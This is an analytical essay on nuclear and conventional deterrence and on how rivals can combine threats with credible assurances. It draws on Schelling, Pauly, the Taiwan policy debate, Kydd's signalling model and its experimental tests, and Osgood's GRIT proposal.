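A threat gives a rival a reason to hold back only if holding back will keep the rival safe. In the 1966 book chapter *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" can deter someone only if it carries the implicit promise "And if you stop I won't."

Strategists call this promise an assurance. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes it from reassurance, which makes rivals seem less threatening to each other. A state that gives an assurance still wants its rival to take its threat seriously. The rival can therefore believe the assurance and still think the state is hostile.

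Suppose a rival would gain *G* from attacking, and that punishment would cost it *P*. It expects punishment with probability *t* if it attacks and *s* if it does not. It will hold back only if

*G* < (*t* − *s*)*P*.

If *P* is 100, *t* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.1, the threat deters any attack worth less than 80 to the rival. Suppose the deterring state then deploys weapons that make punishment certain after an attack (*t* = 1), but also lead the rival to see a 0.4 chance of punishment even if it doesn't attack (*s* = 0.4). The threat now deters only attacks worth less than 60. If *s* rises as high as *t*, the threat deters nothing, however severe the punishment.

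Fear of an unprovoked attack is even more dangerous if the rival could reduce its losses by striking first. Suppose a first strike would cut them from 100 to 60. With *t* at 0.9, the rival would expect to lose 54 by attacking. If it thought there was a 0.6 chance that the other side would attack anyway, it would expect to lose 60 by waiting, so it would do better to attack even if it had nothing to gain. Schelling had this case in mind when he warned that an enemy who expects an attack has more reason to start the war, and to start it sooner.

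A government that wants its threats to work therefore has a selfish reason to limit its rival's distrust. The rival doesn't need to think well of the government. It may expect to be spared if it complies simply because punishment is burdensome and nobody would bother to punish a state that had complied. But a deterrent that expresses unconditional hostility is weaker, because it gives the rival reason to expect punishment even if it complies.

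### Why the promise is hard to make

In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that whatever a state does to make its threats more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma. By different counts, American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time. Pauly thinks rivals often believe the threats but doubt that complying will spare them. He also found that American national security strategies published since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

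Iraq in the 1990s is one of his examples. Saddam Hussein came to believe that the United States would keep its sanctions in place whatever Iraq did, and told his advisers that they could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. A state that makes several demands but has only one punishment can easily create this belief, because the rival may give way on one demand and still be punished for refusing the others.

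Pauly's cases mostly concern compellence, where assurance is harder because a state that gives way under threat may then face a further demand. Deterrence requires a rival only to stay where it is, and Schelling points out that each day the rival stays back and nobody shoots confirms the promise. A deterring state learns little about its rival from quiet years, but the rival may learn something about the deterring state if that state could have attacked without much risk. When each can destroy the other, neither learns much in this way.

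Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, applies the argument to Japan in 1941. In late August, after the United States had cut off oil, Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions. President Franklin Roosevelt answered with two more conditions, and in November the United States added ten further demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they conceded. Jervis's view that the two countries had a real conflict over China may still be right, but Japan's leaders might have waited longer before going to war if they had seen a way to get the oil back.

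In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Pauly cites Russian archival evidence that Khrushchev was preparing to accept this promise even without the secret American offer to remove missiles from Turkey. If Khrushchev had sent his missiles to prevent an invasion, the promise gave him much of what he wanted without requiring him to trust Kennedy in anything else.

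### The dispute over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and threatens to use force if the island moves towards permanent separation. The United States has had no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan since it ended their alliance in 1979. It has usually avoided saying whether it would fight, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

In *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*, Glaser, Weiss and Christensen (2023) supported stronger American and Taiwanese defences but argued that they would deter China only if assurances accompanied them. If Beijing believes that Washington and Taipei will use its restraint to make Taiwan's separation permanent, the prospect of a costly war may not stop it from attacking. The three therefore wanted Washington to say that it would accept any peaceful settlement that Taiwan's people agreed to, and to stop implying that the island was a strategic asset. They also suggested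 that Taiwan's ruling party suspend the clause in its charter that calls for a Republic of Taiwan.

China's own assurances had shrunk. In 1993 Beijing offered to let Taiwan run its own political, military and financial affairs after unification, and pledged to station no troops or administrators there. The offer was missing from its 2000 policy paper, and the pledge was missing from its 2022 paper. Glaser and colleagues asked China to keep its exercises on its own side of the strait and to promise not to use force as long as Taiwan did not seek formal independence.

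Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, replied that China and Taiwan are not in a security dilemma. They take China to be a determined revisionist that wants political control of the island and will be encouraged by concessions. They also say that decades of engagement from the 1990s onwards failed to calm Beijing and helped it become powerful. Glaser and colleagues answered that they had proposed no concessions, and that even a state that wants to change the status quo by force can attack out of fear. The full exchange appears in *How Should America Deter China From Attacking Taiwan?* (2024).

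Both sides can be partly right, because a single gesture may affect both *t* and *s*. If Washington says that it does not support Taiwanese independence, it may lower *s* without changing *t*. If it also sends fewer weapons, both may fall. If *t* drops from 0.9 to 0.6 while *s* drops only from 0.2 to 0.1, the difference between them shrinks from 0.7 to 0.5, and the attempt to calm China has weakened deterrence. Most of the 2023 proposals concern words and symbols, so Kuo and colleagues seem too quick to call them appeasement. But some, such as public American rebukes, would hurt Taiwan, and people in Beijing might read those as a sign that American support was weakening.

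A harder problem is that Washington cannot give China all the assurance it would need. It can promise to accept peaceful unification, but the promise means little to Beijing if Taiwan's voters will never agree to unify. The Quincy Institute's *Deterrence in the Absence of Reassurance Is a Dangerous Game* (2024) treats permanent separation, rather than a failed invasion, as the outcome Beijing most wants to avoid. China could make unification more attractive to Taiwan's voters, but its threats and its treatment of Hong Kong have made it less attractive.

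In Brookings' *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations*, part of a collection of policy briefs by Hass, Blanchette and colleagues (2026), Bonnie Glaser notes that in February 2025 the State Department deleted the words "we do not support Taiwan independence" from a fact sheet, which it later withdrew. She wants officials to restore the old assurances, but warns that if President Donald Trump declared that he "opposes" independence as part of a deal, the concession could encourage Beijing to ask for more.

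Xi Jinping asked for exactly that wording at the White House on 24 September 2026, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi presses Trump to ‘oppose’ Taiwan independence in stark call* reported. Trump had already delayed a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip". After the summit he said that he and Xi had not talked much about Taiwan and that Xi understood how he felt, according to The Straits Times' *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*. If Beijing thinks Washington would trade away its support for Taiwan, it will take the threat less seriously. It will have no better reason to believe the assurance, since a later president could trade that away too.

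Matthew Turpin, in Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, argues that ambiguity suited the 1980s, when China was too weak to invade and was helping the United States against the Soviet Union. He thinks ambiguity may now persuade Chinese leaders that they have an opportunity to attack. He wants Washington to signal clearly that it is willing to fight, but to keep the "One China" policy, under which it recognises Beijing as the only government of China and takes no position on Taiwan's final status. He and Glaser both want to pair a threat with an assurance, and disagree mainly about how explicit the threat should be.

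Turpin also says that Taiwan helps to contain Chinese power, which officials should avoid implying, according to the 2023 article. Yet a democracy has to tell its citizens why they might have to fight. Glaser argues in a 2026 brief that officials should explain Taiwan's importance to the American public, but acknowledges that this could raise tensions with Beijing. A stronger case for defending the island makes it harder for China to believe that Washington would ever accept peaceful unification.

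### How different deterrents look to a fearful rival

Some deterrents make an assurance easier to believe than others, because they are of little use to a state that wants to attack first.

| Form of deterrence | What a rival has to fear | What it may build in response | Protection at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterforce and damage limitation | A first strike that destroys its weapons | More missiles, mobile launchers, submarines, plans to launch on warning | Without it, a state has less chance of limiting the damage if war comes |
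| Missile defence | A first strike, followed by interception of whatever it fires back | More warheads and decoys, weapons that evade the defences | Without it, a state cannot stop even a small or accidental attack |
| Minimal deterrence | Retaliation after its own nuclear attack | Perhaps nothing, unless it wants counterforce of its own | A state that relies on it gives up damage limitation and nuclear protection against lesser attacks |
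| No first use | The same, if it believes the pledge | Perhaps nothing, or larger conventional forces | The state gives up the threat to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons |
| Conventional denial | The failure of its own invasion | Larger invasion forces, or means of pressure short of war | A state that relies on it alone has no answer to nuclear threats |

A government may want counterforce weapons only to protect its people if a war begins. But as McMahan points out, a weapon that can destroy missiles in their silos is also suitable for a first strike. Missiles that carry several warheads, known as MIRVs, make the problem much worse. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one missile. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles can destroy only about 50. If each carries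 ten, the attacker can target all 100 with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve.

Each state would then be safer if it struck first, and both would know it. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of an earlier book by Schelling, compares them to gunslingers who must each shoot as soon as they suspect the other is about to. States that can retaliate after any attack don't have this reason to strike first.

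A rival will consider what missile defence could do in combination with counterforce, even if it looks harmless by itself. A system that can stop 50 warheads is nearly useless against an attack with 1,000, but if a first strike had already destroyed all but 40 of them, it might stop the entire retaliation. McMahan notes that early research on missile defence led to the development of MIRVs, which then raised fears of a first strike. In 2018 Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to American missile defences. The defences gave him a plausible reason for the weapons, though he may have wanted them anyway.

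McMahan defines minimal deterrence as a policy of deterring only nuclear attack, with the smallest arsenal that will reliably do so. The size of that arsenal depends on how much of it the rival could destroy. A state that wants 50 warheads to survive an attack needs 100 if half would survive, but 500 if the rival improves its ability to destroy warheads until only a tenth would. Someone who saw the arsenal grow from 100 to 500 might conclude that the state had given up minimal deterrence, even though it had kept to the policy.

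A state can pledge no first use without changing its forces, so a suspicious rival will look at those forces, as Kidwai did with India's submarines. The state can make the pledge more believable by storing warheads away from missiles, though the weapons may then be easier to destroy. The pledge may also make allies feel less safe if they were relying on the state to use nuclear weapons against an invading army.

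Conventional denial relies less than other forms of deterrence on a rival believing what the defender says. McMahan argues that a threat to defeat an invasion is generally more credible than a threat to retaliate, because it carries less risk for the defender. Glaser and colleagues recommend a form of denial for Taiwan, the "porcupine strategy", which combines coastal and air defences with stores of food and fuel. It would pose little threat to mainland China, although Charles Glaser noted that Beijing may fear a well-defended Taiwan would feel free to declare independence. Turpin expects successful deterrence to push China towards economic pressure and political interference. These would sustain distrust in Taiwan even without an invasion.

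### Doing without nuclear weapons

McMahan wanted the United States to rely on denial alone. It would give up all its nuclear weapons and defend itself with stronger conventional forces, perhaps supported by conscription and a territorial militia. He thought this would remove the main target for a Soviet first strike, prevent an accidental American launch and reassure Moscow about American intentions. The Soviet Union aimed many of its missiles at American silos and bomber bases, so it might also have felt able to dismantle some of them. He also thought the European members of NATO, whose combined economy was larger than the Warsaw Pact's, could afford an adequate conventional defence with American help.

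The main weakness of disarmament is the risk of nuclear blackmail. A nuclear-armed state could threaten to destroy a non-nuclear state's cities one by one until it surrendered. McMahan conceded that disarmament might significantly increase this risk, but he argued that the Soviet Union might hold back because the United States would probably rearm, other frightened countries would build nuclear weapons, and a large and hostile country would be almost impossible to govern.

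These answers are only partly convincing. A blackmailer might want something much easier than the occupation of America, such as its withdrawal from Europe. It could also use the same threat to demand that rearmament stop. In 1945 the United States used nuclear weapons to force the surrender of a country that had none. And if the ability to rearm deters the blackmailer, the United States would still be relying on nuclear deterrence, only with slower retaliation, and Moscow would have reason to watch every American reactor.

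Yet McMahan did not need to show that blackmail was unlikely, because he claimed that nuclear war is so much worse than Soviet domination that people should accept some increase in the risk of domination to reduce the risk of war. Suppose disarmament would cut the chance of nuclear war from 5 to 1 per cent and raise the chance of domination from 1 to 8 per cent. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, whom McMahan discusses, held that under this kind of uncertainty one should minimise the chance of any disaster. That favours deterrence, which carries a 6 per cent total chance of disaster, against 9 per cent for disarmament. But if nuclear war is more than 1.75 times as bad as domination, disarmament has the lower expected harm. McMahan, who was thinking of human extinction, would have put the ratio far higher. His argument is therefore most vulnerable on the probabilities, which nobody knows, and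 on the alternative of minimal deterrence, which might avoid much of both dangers. McMahan left open that minimal deterrence could be better than either policy.

### Perfect deterrence theory

Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour also prefer small arsenals, but for a different reason. Many earlier theorists modelled nuclear deterrence as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and a collision is the worst outcome for both. Zagare objects that peace is not a rational outcome of this game, because each side does better by driving on if the other is sure to swerve. The theorists therefore had to assume that states are rational when threats deter them but irrational enough to carry out their own threats.

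In perfect deterrence theory, a threat is credible only if the state would rationally carry it out if challenged, and states may differ about whether they prefer war to giving way. In a simple version, a Challenger decides whether to make a demand, a Defender decides whether to resist, and if the Defender resists, the Challenger backs down or fights. If the Challenger would rather fight than back down, and the Defender would rather fight than concede, both know that a demand will lead to war. The Challenger then makes the demand if it prefers war to the status quo, even though the Defender's threat is perfectly credible, and otherwise leaves things as they are.

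A Defender can make its adversary prefer the status quo to war by making war more painful or the status quo more tolerable. Assurances over Taiwan are meant to make the status quo more tolerable, since China has more reason to put up with it if it thinks peaceful unification is still possible. In this model, better relations and deterrence can support each other.

The theory also implies that extra destructive power eventually stops strengthening deterrence. Suppose a rival would gain 40 units from an attack. A punishment of 100 that it thinks 90 per cent likely would deter it, because the expected loss is 90, but a punishment of 1,000 that it thinks only 3 per cent likely would not, because the expected loss is 30. Zagare therefore favours minimum deterrence and substantial arms reductions, and opposes both overkill and the spread of nuclear weapons. He adds that threats made on behalf of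 allies become harder to sustain as war grows more destructive. If so, a state that promises not to use nuclear weapons first may lose less than its allies suppose.

Under the theory, a state should reciprocate in negotiations, cooperating if its rival does and refusing if it does not. Zagare cites a study by Paul Huth in which firm but flexible bargaining and matching deployments were associated with success in protecting allies. This evidence supports conditional threats more than any particular size of arsenal. Reciprocity is vulnerable, however, to the kind of misperception that Acemoglu and Wolitzky modelled.

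Some of the theory's findings support the case for superiority more than the case for restraint. Zagare expects deterrence to be more stable when one satisfied power is dominant than when rivals are equal. He also reports a study of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992, which found that settlements imposed by one side lasted longer than negotiated ones. But an imposed settlement may last because the loser can do nothing about it, and the loser may be as distrustful as ever.

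### Restraint, greedy rivals and nervous allies

Opponents of restraint worry most about a rival that is greedy and watchful. Turpin argues that authoritarian governments easily convince themselves that democracies won't fight. WPS Dispatch's *Beijing Sees One Theater. Washington Should, Too* (2026) contends that American deterrence in the Pacific is already weakening, as Trump sends mixed signals and the war with Iran uses up munitions, and calls for clearer commitments to resist Chinese pressure on Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines. On this view, a smaller arsenal or a softer declaration would lead China to think it could safely push harder.

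Allies may want both firmness and restraint from the United States. Glaser warns in a 2026 brief that if the United States failed to defend Taiwan against an unprovoked attack, some allies might seek nuclear weapons of their own. That would give China more to fear and could leave relations worse than the American threat had. But in their reply to Kuo and colleagues in *How Should America Deter China From Attacking Taiwan?*, Glaser and colleagues also argued that Japan, the Philippines and South Korea would be less willing to admit American forces if Washington or Taipei seemed to be upsetting the peace. Jennifer Kavanagh, in Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, doubts that firmness is worthwhile, since China could match higher American spending and Taiwan's autonomy is not, in her judgement, a core American interest.

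Advocates of larger forces now often argue that the United States must deter Russia and China together. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the nuclear forces the United States was planning would not be enough to deter both. Turpin points to their "no limits" partnership and to Chinese support for Russia's war in Ukraine. A government fighting one of them would still have to deter the other, so an arsenal designed for one rival might be too small.

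How much larger the American arsenal must be to deter both Russia and China, rather than just one of them, depends on the form of deterrence. Suppose 100 surviving warheads would deter either rival. If the United States relies on retaliation, it needs 200 surviving warheads, however many weapons its rivals have. If it wants to aim two warheads at every enemy launcher and each rival has 300 launchers, it needs 1,200, plus two more for each launcher either rival adds. Russia and China would each see a force twice as large as the one needed to attack its own launchers. Neither could be sure that the other half was meant for someone else, so each would have a reason to build more launchers, even if American planners had been honest about why they wanted the weapons.

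## How rivals can reassure each other while staying armed

To convince a rival that it has no wish to attack, a government needs to send a costly signal, meaning an action that a hostile state would be less willing to take than a benign one. Peaceful words are not enough, because a hostile state can use them too. Withdrawing troops or scrapping missiles can be such a signal, but it may leave the state exposed if the rival turns out to be hostile. The more a government distrusts its rival, the more dangerous such a step seems.

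### A gesture of the right size

Kydd set out a theory of these signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a 2005 book. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

In the model, each of two states is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. Both begin with the same level of trust, *t*, the probability each assigns to the other being benign. They play two rounds, choosing simultaneously in each whether to cooperate or defect, and they see the result of the first before playing the second. The first round represents a preliminary gesture, and the second represents the main issue between them, such as a large reduction in arms. The payoffs in the first round are those of the second multiplied by α, the stakes of the gesture. If α is 0.2,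 the gesture matters a fifth as much as the main issue.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into an experiment with small sums of money. In dollars, the second round paid:

| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| The player defects and the partner cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
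| The player cooperates and the partner defects | 0 | 0 |

The only difference between the two types is that a benign player would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner, while a hostile one would rather exploit that partner.

With only one round, a benign player would cooperate only if *t* were at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the earlier example of benign states deciding whether to arm. If *t* were lower, two benign players would both defect.

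A first round can change this if benign players cooperate in it, hostile ones defect, and benign players cooperate in the second round only with a partner who cooperated in the first. Whether this pattern holds depends on how much each type gains by being believed benign and how much it loses by cooperating in the first round.

Being believed to be benign matters only if the partner is benign, which has probability *t*. In that case, a benign player gets 1 instead of 1/3 in the second round, through mutual cooperation. A hostile player who pretended to be benign also gets 1 instead of 1/3, by exploiting the partner. The expected gain is therefore 2*t*/3 for both types.

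Hostile and benign players lose different amounts by cooperating in the first round. A hostile player loses α/3 whatever the partner does, because it gets 2/3 instead of 1 from a benign partner and 0 instead of 1/3 from a hostile one. A benign player also loses α/3 if the partner is hostile, but it gains α/3 if the partner is benign, since it prefers cooperating to exploiting. Its expected loss is therefore α(1 − 2*t*)/3.

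Hostile players will not pretend if α/3 is at least 2*t*/3. Benign players will take the risk if α(1 − 2*t*)/3 is no more than 2*t*/3. For *t* below 1/2, cooperation in the first round therefore separates the two types when

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

When *t* is 1/3, the gesture can have stakes from 0.67 to 2. When *t* is 0.1, the stakes have to be between 0.20 and 0.25. Suppose the main issue is whether to scrap 1,000 missiles, and the stakes are proportional to the number scrapped. A state whose rival gives it a 10 per cent chance of being benign would then have to scrap between 200 and 250 missiles first. If it scrapped 150, a hostile state would be willing to do the same, accepting a loss of 0.05 for an expected gain of 0.067. Even a benign state would lose 0.08 by scrapping 300, more than it could expect to gain.

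A workable gesture exists however low *t* is, as long as it is above zero, because a benign state always gives up slightly less by cooperating than a hostile one does. Kydd concluded that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the largest workable gesture is only 1/(1 − 2*t*) times the smallest. If *t* is 0.01, the stakes have to be between 0.0200 and 0.0204, so a government would have to judge the size of its gesture to within about 2 per cent.

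The model also allows both states to defect in both rounds, whatever their types. If each is sure that the other will defect regardless, neither has a reason to make a gesture. Kydd set this outcome aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better. Rivals with decades of competitive routine, like those Mitzen describes, might find this outcome harder to escape.

### What a retained deterrent changes

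In these calculations, a player who cooperates with a hostile partner ends up with nothing. A state that keeps a deterrent has less to fear, because if it withdraws troops from a border and the rival takes advantage, it can still threaten to retaliate against an invasion. One way to illustrate the effect is to raise an exploited player's first-round payoff from 0 to 0.1 per unit of stakes, for both types, and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The 0.1 is invented.

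When *t* is 0.1, a benign player's expected cost falls from 0.267α to 0.177α, so the largest gesture it will risk rises from 0.25 to 0.38. But the deterrent also protects a hostile player who is pretending to be benign, in case its partner is hostile too. The cost of pretending falls from 0.333α to 0.243α, so the smallest gesture that a hostile player will not imitate rises from 0.20 to 0.27. In general, if an exploited player gets *x* per unit of stakes, the limits become

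2*t*/(1 − 3(1 − *t*)*x*) ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t* − 3(1 − *t*)*x*),

as long as the denominator on the right is above zero.

| Initial trust (*t*) | Stakes that work without a deterrent | Stakes that work with one (*x* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 to 2.00 | 0.83 to 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.53 to 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.14 to 0.16 |

Keeping a deterrent therefore widens the range of gestures that work, but the gesture has to be larger. In the missile example, the state would have to scrap about 274 to 377 missiles instead of 200 to 250. A token cut by a well-protected state does little to reassure its rival, because a hostile state with the same protection could safely make the same cut. If the deterrent gave the same protection on the main issue, benign states could also skip the preliminary gesture once *t* reached about 0.41 instead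 of 0.5.

If a deterrent were strong enough to reduce a hostile state's payoff for exploiting its rival from 1 to less than 2/3, the hostile state would cooperate too. Cooperation would then be safe, but it would reveal nothing about intentions, just as quiet years under deterrence reveal little. The most informative gestures therefore concern things that a deterrent only partly protects, such as troops in a disputed valley or support for one side in another country's civil war.

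Another assumption in the illustration is that a deterrent only protects its owner. Counterforce weapons can also make restraint more dangerous for the rival, because if it cuts its missiles, fewer are left to survive a first strike. That would lower the rival's payoff from being exploited and leave it fewer gestures it could safely make.

### The offensive realists' objection

Offensive realists, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, hold that states can hardly ever be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. They think reassuring gestures fail for one of two reasons. If a state is insecure, a meaningful gesture is too dangerous even for a benign government. If it is secure enough to take the risk, a hostile government can make the same gesture to lull its rival while waiting for a better chance to expand. Scholars call this a "Goldilocks problem"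 because the gesture must be neither too big nor too small.

The objection fails as a claim about rational states in Kydd's model, where there is always a size in between, but it is much stronger as a claim about what governments can manage. A government does not know exactly how much its rival trusts it, or how much importance the rival attaches to the missiles the government has scrapped. Suppose that *t* is 0.1 and a state without a deterrent aims for the middle of the range, at 0.225. If the rival values the gesture at 20 per cent less, it will see a gesture of 0.18, which a hostile state would also have been willing to make. When armies are constantly retiring old equipment, the rival may not notice a small cut.

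Changes in power make reassurance even harder, since a rising state may behave well only until it is stronger. Yoder and Haynes accept this, but report that credible signals are still possible in later models.

Their experiment tested whether people find the right size in practice. At Purdue University, 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, played the two-round game repeatedly with randomly chosen partners, producing 8,046 observations. Each pair had a *t* of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 and one of six levels of first-round stakes between 0.2 and 2. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were, earning 50 cents for a correct guess.

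The mechanism worked much as Kydd had described. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative gestures when the stakes were 0.2, but nearly 85 per cent when they were 2, so a gesture at higher stakes was better evidence of good intentions. Players seemed to understand this, because a gesture raised their trust more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the stakes in the first were intermediate.

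But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. It predicts that benign pairs will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, their highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent, and even with *t* at 2/3 it never rose above 54 per cent. With *t* at 1/3, benign pairs cooperated only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, even when the stakes were intermediate.

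Excessive pessimism seems to explain much of the failure. In situations where a rational benign player would have cooperated in the first round, the subjects defected 43.4 per cent of the time. This cost them money. With *t* at 2/3 and stakes of 0.6, a benign player who began by cooperating could expect to earn 91 cents, against 65 cents for one who began by defecting. The players who defected when they should have cooperated also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states, but may describe how some people actually think.

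It is hard to say whether governments would do better than the students. They have intelligence agencies and more time to think, but they also have far more to lose, and a cautious minister may be able to veto a gesture that most of the cabinet supports. The students had the advantage of knowing exactly how likely their partner was to be benign, how much was at stake and what the partner had done. But they could not talk to each other or try a second gesture if the first failed, and none of them had a deterrent to limit the damage.

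The low-trust results matter most to the dispute about deterrence. Distrust made benign players less willing to make the gestures that would have reduced it, so it tended to perpetuate itself. Yet at intermediate stakes, 20 to 40 per cent of benign pairs ended up cooperating, even though trust started so low that rational players with no chance to signal would all have defected. The experiment had no version without the first round of signalling, so some of these pairs might have cooperated anyway.

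### How far armed rivals can cut

Rivals can signal good intentions by reducing their arms, but they may be unable to reduce them very far. In a model published in 2018 by the political scientist James Fearon, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can save money by agreeing to limit their forces, but if those forces become too small, one state may be tempted to build up suddenly and attack before the other can catch up.

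Suppose a state could secretly build 50 weapons before its rival noticed, and an attack would succeed if the attacker had at least 1.5 times as many weapons as its rival. If both states have 200, a cheater would have 250, or 1.25 times as many, which is not enough. If both have 100, a cheater would have 150, and its attack would succeed. The two states can therefore safely reduce their arsenals to just above 100 weapons each. If they could detect cheating sooner, so that neither could hide more than 20 weapons, they could safely go down to just above 40 each.

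This limit is another reason rivals may keep substantial forces after their distrust has eased. But it applies to weapons, not directly to distrust. Two states that have stopped cutting at 100 weapons each can keep learning about each other from their behavior in other matters.

### Reforms at home

A government can also reassure a rival by changing how it treats its own people. A military gesture is risky because the rival may exploit it, but many domestic reforms carry little such risk. When Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, the United States gained no military advantage, and American officials who had been sceptical of Gorbachev took notice.

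A reform of this sort avoids much of the problem of size. Suppose that a benign government would gain 0.2 from a freer press, whatever its rival did, and a hostile government would lose 0.2, because it needs censorship to prepare its people for war. With *t* at 0.1, a hostile government could expect to gain only 0.067 by passing for a benign one, so it would not free the press. A benign government would do so however little it trusted its rival. A more sweeping reform would be a clearer signal without being more dangerous, so reforms have no upper limit like the one on arms cuts.

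However, domestic and foreign policy are only loosely connected. Some repressive governments are content with their borders, and a reforming one may still want its neighbour's territory. If 60 per cent of benign governments would carry out a certain reform, but so would 30 per cent of hostile ones, seeing it would raise *t* only from 0.10 to 0.18. Even this small increase would make military gestures much easier to judge. In Kydd's game without a deterrent, the range of workable stakes would shift from 0.20–0.25 to a wider 0.36–0.57. Domestic change may therefore help most by making a later agreement on arms possible.

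What reassures a rival also depends on what the rival fears. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, some American officials worried about his past links with communists. His government then harshly suppressed communists at home, which helped persuade Washington that he was a reliable partner. The two countries were allies, not rivals deterring each other, but the case shows that an illiberal reform can reassure even a democracy.

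Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' choices at home shape their reputations abroad. A foreign government may judge how a leader would behave in an international crisis by how they handle trouble at home. This can help or hurt a reformer. A leader who gives way to protesters may seem to a rival less hostile but also less willing to fight, so the rival may push harder.

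Domestic signals, such as reforms, weaken the claim that deterrence prevents a relationship from changing, because a government can send them without changing its arsenal. But a government that wants better relations cannot make its rival reform, and its own threats may strengthen the rival's hardliners.

### Osgood's plan

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way for one side to begin reassuring the other in his 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. He thought that each superpower was waiting for the other to make concessions, and that one of them should start by taking a series of small steps without waiting for a treaty. He hoped this would reverse the arms race.

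Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, explains how the plan was meant to work. The initiating state announces a new policy of reducing tension, then takes a step large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger the initiating state's security. It invites the rival to respond without specifying how, since a tense rival would probably think any specific demand excessive. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be somewhat larger. If the rival does not, the initiating state keeps taking small steps for a while, until the rival can hardly deny that the policy has changed.

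Osgood's rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes, also required the steps to vary in kind and place. Cultural, scientific and economic measures could accompany military ones. The rival should not be able to predict the next step, but the state should announce each step publicly before carrying it out. Osgood compared the process to courtship rather than marriage, because each side would respond to the other's moves without having signed anything.

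GRIT does not require either side to disarm first. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, the side that starts the process makes conciliatory gestures without weakening its ability to retaliate. Its deterrent makes these gestures safe to offer. If the rival makes an aggressive move, Osgood recommended responding firmly enough to show that conciliation is not weakness, but with enough restraint to let the process continue.

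In Kydd's model, with *t* at 0.1 and no deterrent, a single step with stakes of 0.045 would prove almost nothing, because a hostile state would lose only 0.015 by imitating it. Imitating five such steps would lose it 0.075, more than the 0.067 it could hope to gain. The initiating state never risks more than 0.045 before seeing how the rival reacts. But if the initiating state follows Osgood's advice and continues without a response, its risks accumulate too. A hostile state might also match the early steps and stop when its losses became large, so the rival's trust should rise slowly.

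The announcements Osgood proposed prove little by themselves, but a rival can learn from them what to look for. A rival that sees a few bombers disappear may assume they were obsolete. If the government has said in advance that it is retiring them to reduce tension, the rival at least has to consider that explanation, and can check whether more steps follow.

Psychologists tested parts of the plan by having people play games of cooperation and competition against a simulated player. In one experiment, subjects cooperated more with a player that followed GRIT than with one in a control condition. The difference appeared even when subjects chose second and could easily have exploited the player's cooperation. It also persisted later in the game, after the player stopped retaliating against exploitation.

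In another experiment, subjects first penalised an opponent, which retaliated to varying degrees or not at all and later sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, subjects who had faced retaliation equal to their own penalties cooperated more than those who had faced retaliation of 5 or 20 points. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent did nothing when subjects took advantage of its promises. But promises from an opponent that had not retaliated at all were not significantly less successful than promises from one that had retaliated equally.

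These results suggest that proportionate retaliation does not prevent people from responding to later conciliation. It remains unclear whether conciliation needs the threat of retaliation, since cooperation continued without that threat in one experiment and declined in the other. The simulated player was sincere by design, and the subjects had no long history of hostility to overcome. A government deciding how to answer a rival's gesture would worry much more about being tricked.

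### The Kennedy experiment

The best-known real example followed the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy argued that both sides in the Cold War had to change. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Time's *Foreign Relations* reports that he also announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would meet in Moscow in July to seek early agreement on a comprehensive test ban.

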